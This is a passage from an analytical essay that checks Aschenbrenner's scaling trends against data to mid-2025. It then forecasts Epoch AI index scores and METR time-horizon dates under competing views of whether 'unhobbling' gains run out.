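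Aschenbrenner counted in a similar way, and after the first year, in June 2025, his trends were roughly holding, as far as public information showed. Among the larger training runs, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were probably 0.2–0.5 OOMs below his trend for computing power, and xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 above it. Published improvements in algorithms added up to about 0.55 OOMs a year, close to his 0.5. The largest single clusters were somewhat behind, with about 100,000 to 150,000 chips when his trend implied 300,000.

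A similar count for unhobbling gives about 0.56 OOMs for the year, though any figure from 0.2 to 0.9 is defensible. That is what he expected, but the figure combines gains that separate papers reported on different benchmarks, and overlapping methods gain less when combined than their separate results add up to. One of the largest items, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, raised a model's first-attempt score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% and belongs to the one-time jump in reasoning. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't have favoured either view much, since the finite-stock and recurring-source models agree in their first year.

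### A worked forecast

Epoch AI's index can be used to forecast the two views separately while counting unhobbling only once. The trend line for reasoning models reaches 166.4 on 1 October 2026 and rises by 14.2 points a year, while the old line for non-reasoning models rose by 6.4 points a year. As a first approximation, the forecast attributes the difference of 7.8 points a year to recent unhobbling and assumes that the other 6.4 continue for three years, until about when Nesov's slowdown would begin.

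The four rows of the table differ only in what happens to the 7.8 points. They can stop immediately (an extreme version of the burst explanation), shrink by 40% a year (the depletion model), shrink more slowly towards a steady level (the refill model with *r* = 1), or continue unchanged.

| What happens to the extra 7.8 points | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 173 | 179 | 186 |
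| Shrink by 40% a year (depletion) | 177 | 187 | 195 |
| Shrink towards a steady level (refill) | 179 | 192 | 204 |
| Continue unchanged (trend) | 181 | 195 | 209 |

After one year, the depletion and refill forecasts differ by only 2 points. If the trend continues, Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 spans 10 points, from 166 to 176. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends more on ordinary noise than on which view is right, unless the extra gains have stopped altogether.

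The forecast for October 2029 is 186 to 195 under the finite-stock view and 204 to 209 under the recurring-source view. The trend reaches 195 in October 2028, a year before the depletion forecast does. So if unhobbling is running out in the way the depletion model describes, extending the trend will by then give dates about a year too early. The 14-point gap between the upper ends of the two ranges is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026).

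The split between 6.4 and 7.8 is the weakest assumption. Part of the 7.8 comes from rapidly growing spending on reasoning training, which no longer counts as unhobbling once it costs about as much as pretraining. But the 6.4 includes older unhobbling, such as better training on human feedback, which could also run out. If only half of the 7.8 points can run out, the depletion forecast for October 2029 rises from 195 to 202 and most of the disagreement disappears. Scores could also exceed the top of the range, because some of the accelerating curves Epoch AI tested predicted about as well as straight lines.

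The same disagreement leads to different dates for reaching a given time horizon. The next table starts from 16 hours, the minimum METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview when it added the model on 8 May 2026, and applies each of METR's three doubling times.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | March 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
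| A working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | November 2028 | February 2030 |

The left column assumes the pace since 2024 will continue, which fits the recurring-source view. The right column assumes a return to the long-run average, which is close to what the burst explanation implies. Their dates for when AI will complete half of month-long software tasks differ by a year, and their dates for year-long tasks differ by two. All the dates could be somewhat early or late because the 16-hour figure is a minimum, at the edge of what METR can measure. A strict finite-stock forecast would give later dates than the right column, since the 196-day average also includes past unhobbling.

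To check the first row, METR would need a new set of software tasks that take skilled people a month. It would also need enough people willing to do each task to measure how long it takes.
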